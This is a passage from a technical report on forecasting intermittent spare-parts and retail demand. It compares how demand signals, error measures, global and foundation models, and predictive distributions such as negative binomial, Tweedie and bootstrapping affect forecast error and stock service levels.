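Varghese and Rossetti varied all three signals across 80 scenarios, combining four levels of CV² of order sizes (0.25 to 0.95), four shares of zero periods (10% to 75%) and five lag-1 correlations between successive order sizes (−0.8 to 0.8). They simulated each scenario 50 times and forecast it with nine set-ups: exponential smoothing, Croston's method and SBA, each with α at 0.1 and 0.2, moving averages over 9 and 19 periods, and the average of the whole record.

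The scenario with the highest MAE had a CV² of 0.95 and only 10% zeros. The table shows how far below that maximum each scenario's MAE was, for SBA with α = 0.2 and a correlation of −0.8.

| CV² of sizes | 10% zeros | 30% zeros | 52% zeros | 75% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.88 | 13.75 | 13.73 | 13.88 |
| 0.50 | 13.29 | 13.23 | 13.34 | 13.65 |
| 0.75 | 11.76 | 11.75 | 12.12 | 12.81 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.77 | 2.51 | 6.71 |

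Error rises with CV² in every column. Along the rows, more zeros always lower the error at a CV² of 0.95, but at 0.25 and 0.5 they first raise it slightly and then lower it. Varghese and Rossetti found the same pattern with the other methods and error measures, and at every level of correlation.

The variance formula explains how the error changes along each row. If the mean order size stays the same, the variance of demand is largest when the share of zeros is (1 − CV²)/2. This peak is at 37.5% zeros for a CV² of 0.25, 25% for 0.5, 12.5% for 0.75 and 2.5% for 0.95. In the last case, the peak is below the smallest share of zeros in the experiment, so the error can only fall as the share of zeros rises. The formula describes squared error and the table shows absolute error, but the turning points agree well.

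The formula does not explain the jump in error between the last two rows. With 10% zeros, raising the CV² from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 1.5 units of error. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.95 adds 11.8, although the formula gives a rise of only 11% in the standard deviation. Varghese and Rossetti offer no reason and do not list the mean order sizes, but larger orders in the top four scenarios would explain the jump. Going from 10% to 75% zeros lowers the error by 6.7 units at a CV² of 0.95 and by about 1 unit at 0.75. If mean orders were equal, the formula would give similar falls at both CV² values, so the orders at 0.95 were probably about five times as large. If so, much of the apparent effect of CV² comes from volume.

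Dividing the error by mean demand reverses part of the ranking. The scenario that Varghese and Rossetti rank as hardest has an error floor of 1.07 times mean demand. A scenario with a CV² of 0.25 and 75% zeros, which they group with the easiest, has a floor of 2.0 times mean demand.

The experiment also led to a chart that assigns a method to each combination of difficulty and correlation. For hard series without correlation, it uses the plain average of the whole record, which is sensible because no other weighting estimates a constant mean more precisely. On twenty randomly chosen items from the US Navy's stock, the chart's methods had an MAE 7.03% lower on average than the Navy's existing method, which was that same plain average. Twenty items is a small sample, and the test did not compare the chart with using any other single method for every item. The gain is also in MAE, which a method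 can lower on sparse series just by forecasting lower demand.

### Two million series with errors relative to the mean

In *'Horses for Courses' in Demand Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Makridakis and colleagues (2014) simulated 2.16 million intermittent series, 10,000 for each combination of six ADIs (1 to 4), six levels of CV² (0 to 2) and six record lengths (24 to 108 periods). They forecast the next 12 periods of each series with nine methods and divided each absolute error by the mean of the past record.

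For each method they fitted a regression of the error on the ADI, the CV², the record length and the number of periods ahead. The published coefficients are standardised, meaning that each gives the change in error, in standard deviations, when a factor rises by one standard deviation. Every combination occurred equally often, so the factors were uncorrelated, and squaring a coefficient gives the share of the variation in error that the factor explains:

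| Method | Average error | ADI | CV² of sizes | Record length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last period's demand | 1.212 | 52% | 31% | 0.4% |
| SES, α = 0.1 | 1.015 | 68% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Croston | 1.024 | 70% | 20% | 0.6% |
| SBA | 1.013 | 71% | 19% | 0.6% |
| TSB | 0.988 | 64% | 24% | 0.2% |

The ADI explains two to four times as much of the variation in error as the CV². Most of this difference follows from how the error floor is calculated. The same regression on the floor, calculated for the same 36 combinations of ADI and CV² without any forecasting, gives 61% for the ADI and 35% for the CV². The floor depends on the ADI multiplied by 1 + CV², so neither factor is more important in itself. The ADI explains more partly because it varied by a factor of four in the experiment, while 1 + CV² varied by a factor of three. The CV² would explain more in a warehouse where most parts have similar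 gaps between orders and very different order sizes.

Petropoulos and colleagues found it remarkable that record length had so little influence on the errors and that the number of periods ahead had none, and they called for research into the reasons. Both results can be explained by their simulated demand, which was independent from period to period. Under independence, every future month is equally uncertain, and estimating the mean from 24 months instead of knowing it adds only about 2% to the RMSE of a one-month forecast. Real demand drifts, so the number of periods ahead would matter more. Because the simulated demand was independent, the experiment also can't show how autocorrelation affects errors.

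Petropoulos and colleagues used their regressions to recommend TSB or a moving average when ADI is high, and SES, Croston's method or SBA when CV² is high. They based this advice on how steeply each method's error rises with each factor, which is a poor guide to which method has the lower error. For example, the forecast that repeats last period's demand has the smallest ADI coefficient of the nine methods but by far the largest average error. Petropoulos and colleagues exclude it for high ADIs, but only because it would leave the planner with too little stock.

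They tested this kind of selection on real data only for faster-moving series, 1,428 monthly records from the M3 forecasting competition. A similar regression chose the method for each series. Using only the method it predicted would be best gave an sMAPE of 15.9%, worse than using SES for every series (15.3%). The improvement came from averaging the forecasts of up to six of the most promising methods, which lowered the sMAPE to 13.8%, about the same as the best single method in the competition (13.85%).

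### Scores that measure pattern instead of spread

Researchers have recently studied autocorrelation more than the other two signals, mostly through scores that reduce the dependence in a record to one number. Some studies report very high correlations between these scores and forecast error, but the size of the correlation depends heavily on what the researchers compared.

Wang, Klee and Roos calculated spectral predictability, the score based on spectral entropy, for the Walmart sales data of the M5 competition. They then forecast the data with exponential smoothing, a tree-based method and the foundation model Chronos. The correlation between the score and wMAPE was about −0.9. But they compared levels of the business, from total sales (daily score 0.37) through categories (0.36) and departments (0.34) to single products (0.25). Total sales have no zeros and little relative variation,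 so the share of zeros or the whole-series CV would have put the levels in the same order. A planner can't use this result to judge which of two products is harder to forecast. Wang, Klee and Roos add that their analysis can't determine which model to choose at a given score.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator*, used published results for 51 models on the 28 collections of the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Collections with higher spectral predictability scores tended to have lower errors (the rank correlation with sMAPE was −0.65). Above a score of 0.5, foundation models applied without further training had errors 20% to 60% lower than statistical and deep-learning models. Below 0.4 they had no clear advantage, and below 0.2 all kinds of model did similarly badly. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore suggest computing the score first and trying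 models that need little compute when it is low.

The rule may not carry over to other models. Smaller experiments in the same paper compared a simple linear model with a forecaster built on a language model. In three of four domains, the linear model's lead grew as the predictability score rose, so higher predictability favoured the simpler method.

The rule is of little use for intermittent demand. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend records of more than 1,000 periods, which is 83 years of monthly data. Individual Walmart products have an average score of 0.25, so the advice for nearly all of them would be to use a method that takes little compute. For sparse data, the score's correlation with sMAPE is also partly a result of how sMAPE is calculated, because any positive forecast gets the worst possible value in a period without demand. The one domain with many gaps, heart rates from Fitbit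 wristbands, had the weakest correlation between score and squared error, at −0.38 against −0.68 to −0.75 elsewhere. Those gaps arose when people took the device off, so they resemble stockouts more than a lack of demand.

Wang, Klee and Roos also tested the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two similar stretches of a series diverge. It is a worse choice for sparse records because stretches of zeros resemble each other. Once more than 80% of the values are zero, the exponent can fall and make an erratic series look stable. They advise using it only when fewer than 70% of the values are zero. That excludes the typical Royal Air Force part and puts Series A and B at the limit.

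Two newer scores correlate strongly with forecast errors on data without this problem. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error that a linear forecast could achieve in each test window. On electricity and weather records, the estimate correlates at about 0.8 or more with the errors of five models. However, the calculation uses the window's actual future values, so a planner can't have the estimate in advance. Both the estimate and the models' errors also grow when the future is volatile. The more useful finding is that predictability changed over time within the same series, so a score from an old record may be out of date.

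*Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) scores predictability by finding past stretches that resemble each other and checking whether what followed was also similar. The score correlates with forecasting performance at 0.96 for weather and 0.83 for influenza rates. It compares the shapes of the stretches that follow, and a stretch of zeros has no shape to compare. If a part has no orders in 90% of months and its orders arrive independently, about 28% of its twelve-month stretches contain no orders.

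### One series at a time

The correlations are much lower across individual series. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, used 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition. Mutual information measures how much knowing one value reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also detects patterns that autocorrelation misses. Catt used only the past record to calculate the mutual information between the present value and the value 1 to 18 months later, and compared it with the MASE of the forecasts.

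Mutual information had an average rank correlation with accuracy of 0.11 for exponential smoothing and 0.13 for N-BEATS, a neural network. For autocorrelation, the figures were 0.09 and 0.11. Each signal explains only 1% to 2% of the differences in rank between series. Still, the median MASE in the tenth of series with the highest mutual information was 29% lower for exponential smoothing and 37% lower for N-BEATS than in the lowest tenth. A planner can use such a score to divide thousands of products into easier and harder groups, but it is close to useless for predicting the error of one product in one month.

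M4 series are also very unlike spare parts, with a typical lag-1 autocorrelation above 0.95, and Catt warns that the results may differ for intermittent series. In principle, mutual information suits intermittent series well because uneven order sizes don't dilute it. In the earlier example where orders come in runs, the lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.41 for Series A and 0.21 for Series B, but the mutual information is 0.12 for both. In the same units, which are Catt's, the medians for the M4 categories range from 1.27 to 1.61. Mutual information is hard to estimate for intermittent series, however, because Catt's method uses distances between neighbouring points and assumes continuous values, while 49% of all pairs of successive months in Series A are the same point, with zero in both months.

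Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, shows that mutual information equals the largest possible improvement in log loss, a measure that penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what then happens. When mutual information is near zero, no method can do materially better than the long-run distribution of demand under any error measure. The simulation of Series A by Ebrahim and colleagues is consistent with this. A model built for intermittent demand, which could use either a constant or a changing demand probability, selected the constant one for 791 of 797 series and performed about as well as the past record. The limit applies only to the information used in the calculation, so other information, such as a maintenance schedule or promotion calendar, can still improve the forecast.

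### When the calendar explains the variation

Much of the criticism of the whole-series CV concerns variation a forecaster can foresee. A long-standing advocate of the CV as a quick test accepts part of this criticism in *The "avoidability" of forecast error (Part 2)* (2013), a blog post from the software company SAS. A very low CV does mean a series is easy to forecast, but a high CV may come from a recurring seasonal pattern, which a model can capture.

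A garden product might sell exactly 3 units every month from April to September and nothing from October to March. Half its months have no demand, so its ADI is 2, and the CV² of its demand sizes is 0. The usual scheme classes it as intermittent, and the formula gives an error floor of 100% of mean demand. Yet anyone who has seen one full year of sales can forecast it without error. Its autocorrelation, 0.67 at lag 1 and 1 at lag 12, shows the regular pattern that the other two signals don't capture.

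The objection is much weaker when the season changes only the chance of an order. In the earlier version of Series A with a busy and a quiet half of the year, knowing the season perfectly lowers the error by only 8%, so the whole-series CV is nearly right.

An analyst could answer the objection by measuring variation around a seasonal profile instead of the overall mean, but a sparse product needs a long record for that. If the forecaster of this seasonal series estimates a separate average for each calendar month, each average rests on three values after three years. The mean squared error is then 13% above the variance of demand, compared with 2% for a single overall average. The monthly averages have a lower error only after about five years. A forecaster who already knows which months belong to the busy half can estimate just two averages and improve on the overall average much sooner.

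In *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, Morlidge tries to determine which part of the forecast error is avoidable. A flat forecast's error is entirely avoidable for the garden product, but for the original Series A only the small error in estimating the mean is avoidable.

### Signals from eight orders

Another objection is that planners have to estimate the signals from past orders. If the order sizes of Series B follow an exponential distribution, which matches their variance, the average CV² calculated from n orders is (n − 1)/(n + 1) instead of 1. That is 0.92 with 25 orders and 0.78 with eight, the number in a typical seven-year record for a Royal Air Force part. About 30% of eight-order records give a value below 0.49, which makes the lumpy product look intermittent. Two such records would put the same product in different classes about 42% of the time.

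The ADI has the same problem near its cut-off. A product with demand in 85% of months has an ADI of 1.18, which is below the cut-off. But in 14% of two-year records, it will have at least six empty months by chance, which raises its estimated ADI to 1.33 or more, above the cut-off. *Data driven adaptive demand classification integrating prediction*, which uses warehouse data, also finds that fixed thresholds often work poorly for borderline cases.

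Estimation error affects the calculated error floor less than it affects the class labels. For a part with 90% zeros, estimating CV² as 0.78 instead of 1 lowers the floor from 4.36 to 4.10 times mean demand, or 6%. Uncertainty in the share of months with demand matters more. With about eight orders in 84 months, the standard error of that share is a third of its value, which shifts the floor by about 17%. A planner who uses the numbers and ignores the class names is therefore less affected when a few more months of data arrive.

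### What each signal adds once the other two are known

The real collections described earlier show roughly how much each signal can change the floor. A product with 50% zeros, a CV² of 0.49 and no autocorrelation has a floor of 1.41 times mean demand. With the other two signals held fixed, raising the share of zeros from 22% (car parts) to 90% (Royal Air Force parts) raises the floor almost fourfold, from 0.95 to 3.73. Raising only the CV² from 0.35 to 2.46 (industrial spare parts) raises the floor not quite twofold, from 1.30 to 2.43. Adding only an autocorrelation of 0.41 at lag 1, which takes strong runs of orders and fairly even sizes, lowers the floor by 9%.

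When the ADI and the CV² are available, autocorrelation adds little to an estimate of difficulty, but unlike them, it shows whether a forecaster has any reason to move away from a flat forecast. The ADI and the CV² are interchangeable for estimating the error floor, though knowing each separately shows whether advance notice of order dates or of order quantities would help more.

How much a signal adds also depends on the error measure. The table gives the lowest RMSE for four products in three forms. In the third row, the autocorrelation decays geometrically as the lag increases.

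| Product | RMSE in units | Relative to mean demand | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 2.54 | 1.69 | 0.71 |
| Series A with orders ten times as large | 25.4 | 1.69 | 0.71 |
| Series A with an autocorrelation of 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| Series B | 3.57 | 2.38 | 0.71 |

Error in units depends mostly on volume, as it probably did in Varghese and Rossetti's experiment. Error relative to the mean follows the ADI and the CV², as Petropoulos and colleagues found. RMSSE depends on neither, since it is 0.71 for every independent series. It changes only with autocorrelation. For a lag-1 autocorrelation of r, the best possible RMSSE is √((1 + r)/2), so positive autocorrelation makes a product easier to forecast but worsens its score, because it also makes repeating last month's demand a better forecast.

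## Do more powerful models or full distributions overcome the difficulty?

A more powerful model lowers the error only if demand has a pattern that a simple average misses. Series A has no such pattern, so no model can bring its RMSE below 2.54 units. A full predictive distribution does not lower this minimum error, but it shows how likely a large demand is, which the planner needs to know to decide how much stock to hold.

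### Learning from many products at once

Croston's method and SBA are local models, fitted to each product separately, so they have about eight orders to learn from for a typical Royal Air Force part. A global model is one forecasting function fitted to all products together, so it can learn from the roughly 42,000 months with demand across the 5,000 Air Force parts. It can also use information such as prices, promotions and the calendar, whose effects are hard to estimate from one sparse record.

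Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved in 2021 that a global model, which uses one function for every product, can match the forecasts of a local method, which fits each product separately. *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series* (Mścisz, 2026) explains the argument. A local method gives two identical records the same forecast, so one sufficiently flexible function from records to forecasts can reproduce all of its forecasts. The proof doesn't require the products to be related. Fitting one function per product also adds parameters with every new product, while a global model keeps the same number, so the global model has the advantage when there are many products with short records.

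The M5 competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast 28 days of Walmart sales, made global models popular for retail data. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes 42,840 series, of which 30,490 were for single products in single shops and the rest were totals of these. Entrants could use data including prices, promotions, weekdays and special events (University of Nicosia, *M5 competition*). According to Mścisz, all of the top 50 entries were machine-learning methods trained across series. Most of the leading entries used LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

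The winner's error was 77.9% lower than that of Croston's method for total sales, but less than 10% lower for single products. Total sales have no zeros and a strong weekly pattern, so a good model can improve the forecast a lot. For a single product's daily sales, most of the error comes from not knowing which customers will come in and buy the product.

### Global models on sparse industrial data

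The M5 organisers suggested that global models may have done well because Walmart's series rise and fall together. Mścisz tested global models on less favourable data, weekly shipments of 1,200 products from an industrial label producer. The average product had no shipments in 91% of weeks, and the products shared no seasonal pattern. Each method forecast three successive 13-week periods. The table gives the volume-weighted average of the products' RMSSEs (WRMSSE) and the error in each product's 13-week total, relative to total demand. ADIDA forecasts from totals over longer periods.

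| Forecast | WRMSSE, weekly | Error in 13-week totals |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every week | 0.247 | 100% |
| LightGBM, one model for all products | 0.259 | 77% |
| TSB | 0.283 | 106% |
| ADIDA | 0.303 | 131% |
| LightGBM, one model per product | 0.362 | 136% |
| Past mean | 0.419 | 263% |
| Croston | 0.620 | 752% |

The global LightGBM did better than every local method in all three periods. Its error was 29% lower than that of the same algorithm fitted to each product separately, so pooling the data helped. Its weekly error was still higher than that of a zero forecast in two of the three periods. This is partly because averaging each series' RMSSE over a short test favours a zero forecast, as described earlier. On 13-week totals, which matter more for planning production, LightGBM was the only method to do better than zero in every period.

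The poor result of the past mean shows that these products did not have a constant demand probability. Total demand halved between the first and last test periods, and 722 of the 1,200 products had no shipments in any test period. Croston's method updates only when an order arrives, so it kept forecasting a median of 5,801 units a week for those products. A global model has an advantage over a local one here because it can learn from hundreds of products what follows a long run of zeros, which a single product's record rarely shows. For products with more than 90% zeros, though, LightGBM's error in the 13-week totals was 145%, again worse than a forecast of zero.

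The other global model, a neural network called DeepAR, failed. In the first period it forecast between 12.58 and 12.66 units for every product, while average demand was 1,428. Mścisz did not tune it, so this result is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. Mścisz describes a 2022 study by Spiliotis and colleagues on 3,300 products from a Greek retailer, where boosted trees fitted to each product separately did better than those fitted across all products. On the 710 intermittent and lumpy products in that study, SBA did about as well as the best of them.

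Kislinskii and Hameed combined the two approaches on the Royal Air Force parts, where boosted trees alone had a poor RMSSE. CatBoost predicted whether a month would have any demand, and IMAPA, which averages forecasts made at several period lengths, predicted the quantity. Compared with IMAPA alone, the combination lowered the MAE by 25% over three months and 19% over twelve. It lowered the RMSSE by 10% over three months but only 1% over twelve. Setting more months to zero would produce the same pattern, so the gain may not come from predicting the timing of orders.

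In the largest comparison, which covers more than 40,000 series, Damato and colleagues tested seven global and five local models on Walmart sales, online retail, two collections of car data and the Air Force parts. The best was TiDE, a fairly small neural network, which generally had lower quantile losses than the local models even without price or calendar data. Larger transformer networks took longer to run and were less accurate. LightGBM and the largest transformer also gave noticeably different results when retrained from another random start. The main exception to TiDE's lead was the Air Force parts, where the quantiles of each part's past demand, which require no model, gave the best RMSSE and the best results at the 80% and 90% levels.

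### Thirty-eight methods on a live contract

Chin and colleagues tested 38 forecasting methods, from moving averages to foundation models, to see which would help a spare-parts operator fill orders. The operator's contract covers parts for 41 fleets of equipment, and an order counts as filled only if every part on it is available. The tests covered 4,021 of the operator's parts, with 69 months of history and a 12-month test period. They also used 500 Air Force parts and monthly totals for 250 Walmart products.

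Chin and colleagues calculate MASE by dividing a method's error in forecasting total demand over a six-month lead time by the error of a reference forecast for the same six months. The usual MASE scales errors by past data instead. Their reference forecast is six times the average monthly demand over the last three months of history. Suppose that average is 2 units, so the reference is 12, and actual demand is 10. A method that forecasts 9 has an error of 1 against the reference's 2, and scores 0.5. If actual demand is 12, the reference error is zero, so the method's error of 3 units enters the average undivided.

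This rule matters a lot for sparse parts. If a part has 90% zeros and its orders arrive independently, there is a 39% chance that the last three months of history and the six test months are all empty. The reference is then exact, and every unit that a method forecasts adds a full point to its score. Forecasts near the median also score better. For such a part, the median is zero even over six months, because there is a 53% chance of no orders.

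The table gives this MASE for eight of the methods. It also shows the share of the operator's real orders that each method's stock levels would have filled completely, and how much stock that would have taken.

| Method | MASE, contract parts | MASE, Air Force parts | Complete orders | Stock (naive = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 2.01 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small (foundation model) | 0.90 | 1.06 | 57% | 0.54 |
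| TimesFM (foundation model) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.15 | 1.17 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 4.10 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai (foundation model) | 3.32 | 14.18 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 8.06 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 7.38 | 91% | 1.49 |

A weighted moving average had the lowest error on the contract parts, ahead of the most elaborate models. But the ranking depends on how the error is calculated. When Chin and colleagues divided the sum of all errors by the sum of all reference errors, so that no single part could dominate, the foundation models did best. Chin and colleagues also found that the best moving average covered fewer months as zeros became more common. Above 80% zeros, it covered only one month, so it usually forecast zero.

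Differences between methods were also uncertain. Chin and colleagues sorted the parts into 31 demand patterns, such as lumpy with a trend or intermittent with a sudden change of level, and ranked all 38 methods within each. The average ranks of the best twenty ran from 11.0 to 20.1. The statistical test could only distinguish methods whose average ranks differed by at least 10.9, so it could not distinguish the top 28 from the best one. Every type of method did poorly in some patterns.

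### Accuracy and filled orders

Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders, using the textbook stock formula from the first section throughout. Methods with lower MASE tended to fill fewer orders. The rank correlation between accuracy and complete orders was −0.555, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to −0.26. Several of the 38 methods are nearly identical, but the correlation was stronger, at −0.88, with only one method from each of the eight types.

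Bias explains much of this. Over twelve months, Croston's method forecast an average of 8.9 units too many per part, and TimesFM 8.3 too few. Under a common stock rule, a low forecast means little stock. A shortage matters even more when orders must be complete. If an order lists five parts and each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of such orders can be filled completely.

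An experiment with TimesFM shows that lowering forecasts can improve their MASE. Chin and colleagues multiplied the model's forecasts for 500 parts by a range of factors. Cutting every forecast by a quarter gave the lowest MASE, 0.859 compared with 0.945 for the original forecasts. But it also reduced the share of months with demand in which stock covered that demand, from 64% to 59%. Removing the bias required multiplying the forecasts by about 1.39, which raised that share to 68% but needed 76% more stock.

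The methods that filled more orders also held more stock, so the correlation of −0.555 doesn't show that their forecasts were better. Chronos-Bolt-small filled as many orders as the weighted moving average with little more than half the stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimised its own cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Even at the largest safety factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too much reached 97% to 98%. The factor multiplies each method's own estimate of the standard deviation, so the estimates for TimesFM and the weighted moving average were probably too low as well.

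The relationship between forecast accuracy and stock performance also depends on the data. Chin and colleagues had no order lists for the public collections, so they measured how often stock fully covered demand in the months that had any. The correlation between accuracy and this measure was −0.58 for the contract parts, −0.17 for the Air Force parts and +0.36 for the Walmart products. The Walmart products had demand in about 95% of test months, which suggests that accurate forecasts are also useful for stocking when there are few zeros.

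Chin and colleagues traced part of the bias in another foundation model, Chronos-2, to the way it prepares its input. The model subtracts the mean of the record and divides by the standard deviation, and when most months are zero, this mean is far below a typical order. They computed both numbers from the non-zero months only, without retraining the model. The MASE rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but the bias almost vanished and the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%, the same as the naive forecast. Retraining the model on the operator's data, in 31 variants, never lowered its error.

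### Distributions that fit lumpy demand

A predictive distribution matters most for high service targets. If order sizes in Series B follow an exponential distribution, the 23 units that the bell-curve formula gave for a 90% target over seven months are correct. For a 99% target, however, the formula gives 33 units when 41 are needed. Stocking 33 units would meet demand in only 97% of cases, because lumpy demand has a longer upper tail than the bell curve.

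The negative binomial distribution covers whole numbers and has a variance larger than its mean. It is a compound Poisson distribution, in which a Poisson-distributed number of customers each place an order of random size. In the negative binomial, these sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, as Syntetos and colleagues explain, so orders for one unit are the most common. A negative binomial with the mean and variance of Series B over seven months has a 99% quantile of 43 units, close to the correct 41.

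The negative binomial distribution fits Series A badly. With the right monthly mean and variance, it gives a 52% chance of no demand and an 18% chance of exactly one unit, while the true figures are 70% and about 0.5%. Its two parameters can't match the mean, the variance and the share of zeros at once, and it has no second peak around 5 units. A hurdle distribution solves this by treating occurrence and size separately, as Croston did. One parameter sets the chance of an order, and a separate distribution, shifted up by one unit so that it can't be zero, gives the size.

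The Tweedie distribution is another compound Poisson distribution, in which order sizes follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of positive values. If λ is the average number of orders per period, the chance of no demand is e^(−λ), and

variance = φ × mean^ρ

where φ measures dispersion and ρ lies between 1 and 2. Its three parameters can match the mean, the variance and the share of zeros together. Series B needs a λ of 0.36 and a ρ of 1.5, in the middle of the range. Series A needs a ρ of 1.02, at the very edge, because its orders are so even.

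Many boosted-tree programs offer a "Tweedie loss" that only roughly approximates the distribution, because it fixes φ at 1 and drops a term that shapes the upper tail. Damato and colleagues trained the same model with the full distribution and with the approximation. On Walmart data, the approximation raised the loss at the 99% quantile from 1.16 to 1.37 but hardly changed the loss at the median. A model trained with the approximation can forecast the mean well and still be a poor guide to safety stock.

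The M5 competition had a second contest for distributions, in which entrants forecast nine quantiles from 0.5% to 99.5% for every series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). One entry used negative binomial distributions, seasonal factors for each department and simulated sales paths, according to its summary, quoted in Minimize Regret's *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021). The entry came sixth of 909 overall and first for single products in single shops, where zeros are most common.

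### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping draws repeatedly from past orders, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a distribution. The patented Markov-chain method of Willemain, Smart and Schwarz draws demand for each month of the lead time and adds up the months. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of total lead-time demand that a planner needs.

Jittering varies the past order sizes by replacing each size X with 1 + INT(X + Z√X), where Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and INT drops the decimals. If the result is zero or less, the method keeps X. Jittering raises the average size of a large order by about half a unit, and that of a one-unit order to 1.68 units. This is a considerable upward bias for products that mostly sell one at a time.

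Syntetos and colleagues compared this bootstrapping method with SES, Croston's method and SBA in stock simulations of more than 7,000 products, using a negative binomial distribution for lead-time demand with the three simpler methods. For the costume jewelry, bootstrapping was slightly better at high stock levels, with service about one percentage point higher at an investment of $175,000. For the electronic spare parts, which are lumpier and have longer lead times, SES left €1.4 million of orders waiting and bootstrapping left €2.2 million, both at an investment of €35 million. Syntetos and colleagues doubted that bootstrapping was worth its added complexity.

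None of the methods reached the highest targets for the spare parts. SES achieved 95% against a 99% target, and Syntetos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors in the estimated parameters. Croston's method gave better service than SBA on these parts because its forecasts are biased upwards and so lead to more stock. Chin and colleagues found the same effect on their contract parts.

### How well does the past record do?

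The simplest predictive distribution is the record of past demand. If demand was 6 units or fewer in 90% of past months, the forecast for the 90% quantile is 6. On simulated Series A data, this kind of forecast matched the foundation model TimesFM-3. Real demand data contain more information that other methods can use.

Damato and colleagues compared the past record with TweedieGP, which combines a Tweedie distribution with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth change over time. TweedieGP tracks changes in mean demand, and its distribution allows for uncertainty about that mean. The table gives the quantile loss divided by the past record's loss on its own history; lower is better.

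| Data | 90%: past record | 90%: TweedieGP | 99%: past record | 99%: TweedieGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, daily | 1.57 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Online retail, daily | 2.31 | 2.20 | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| Auto, monthly | 1.48 | 1.42 | 4.32 | 2.56 |
| Car parts, monthly | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.86 | 1.56 |
| Air Force parts, monthly | 1.10 | 1.14 | 2.12 | 2.09 |

TweedieGP's advantage at the 90% level is largest for the Walmart products, which have over five years of daily sales in which demand can drift. At the 99% level it is largest for the Auto series, which have only 18 months of history. That is too few months to estimate the 99% level from past demand alone, so the forecast has to rely on a fitted distribution. For the Air Force parts, forecasts taken directly from past demand were as good as the Gaussian process's at both levels.

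The *fable.intermittent* benchmark, in which Damato and colleagues tested eleven probabilistic methods on four collections, gives similar results. One method used the past record itself as the forecast. Another fitted five standard distributions to the record and kept the best fit. Both ignore the order of the data. The table compares them with whichever of the eleven methods scored best in each column. The quantile scores are pinball losses divided by the naive forecast's MAE.

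| Data | RMSSE: past record | RMSSE: best | 99.5%: past record | 99.5%: fitted distribution | 99.5%: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Pasta | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Air Force parts | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.209 |
| Walmart products | 0.899 | 0.830 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

A model that follows changes over time improved mean forecasts much only for the Walmart products, where the gain was 8%. At the 99.5% quantile, the past record used directly as the forecast ranked last of the eleven methods on the short Auto series, and fitting a distribution to the same few months halved its loss. The past record ranked second on the Walmart series, which had about 1,900 days of sales. A planner with a short record therefore gains more from choosing a suitable distribution than from modelling change.

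A poorly chosen distribution can also make forecasts worse. Two of the eleven methods assumed a normal distribution, and one of them came close to the best RMSSE for the Air Force parts. But its loss at the median was 0.54, against 0.32 for the past record, because a symmetric distribution puts the median at the mean even when the true median is zero.

These scores are all for single days or months, but a planner needs a forecast of total demand over a lead time. For Series B with exponential order sizes, the 99.5% quantile is about 20 units for one month and 46 for seven months. Adding up seven monthly quantiles would give a stock of 143. Using a one-month quantile for the whole lead time, on the other hand, can set too little stock. Chin and colleagues tested a hurdle model whose 70% quantile was zero for 61% of the parts, so it set no stock for them. This looks like a one-month quantile,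 since the median part had no demand in 75% of months. Over seven months, such a part has only a 13% chance of no orders if the months are independent, and its 70% quantile is well above zero.

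## What does adding demand up over longer periods do to the three signals?

Adding demand up over longer periods, which forecasters call temporal aggregation, changes all three signals. Series A, for example, has no demand in 70% of months, but it has almost no years without demand. In *Improving forecasting via multiple temporal aggregation*, Petropoulos and Kourentzes (2014) treat intermittence as a matter of degree, since any product has empty periods if the periods are short enough. Aggregation can also move a lumpy product into the smooth class while much of the difficulty remains.

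### Adding up independent months

Suppose a planner adds up demand over k months, and the months are independent. A total is zero only if all k months are empty, so

share of zero totals = (1 − p)^k

The chance that a total contains any demand is p_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the ADI of the totals is 1/p_k.

Both the mean and the variance of independent months add up, so both are k times as large for the total, while the squared mean is k² times as large. If V is the squared whole-series CV of the monthly record, then

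squared whole-series CV of totals = V / k

The standard deviation relative to the mean therefore falls by a factor of √k. In *A systemic view of the ADIDA framework*, Spithourakis, Petropoulos and colleagues derive the same factor for random noise.

The third formula follows from the rule that 1 plus the squared whole-series CV equals the ADI times (1 + CV² of sizes). That rule holds for any record, including a record of totals. Putting in V/k and 1/p_k gives

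CV² of non-zero totals = p_k × (1 + V/k) − 1

For Series A, V is 2.87. Over four months, p_k is 0.76 and V/k is 0.72, so the CV² is 0.76 × 1.72 − 1 = 0.30.

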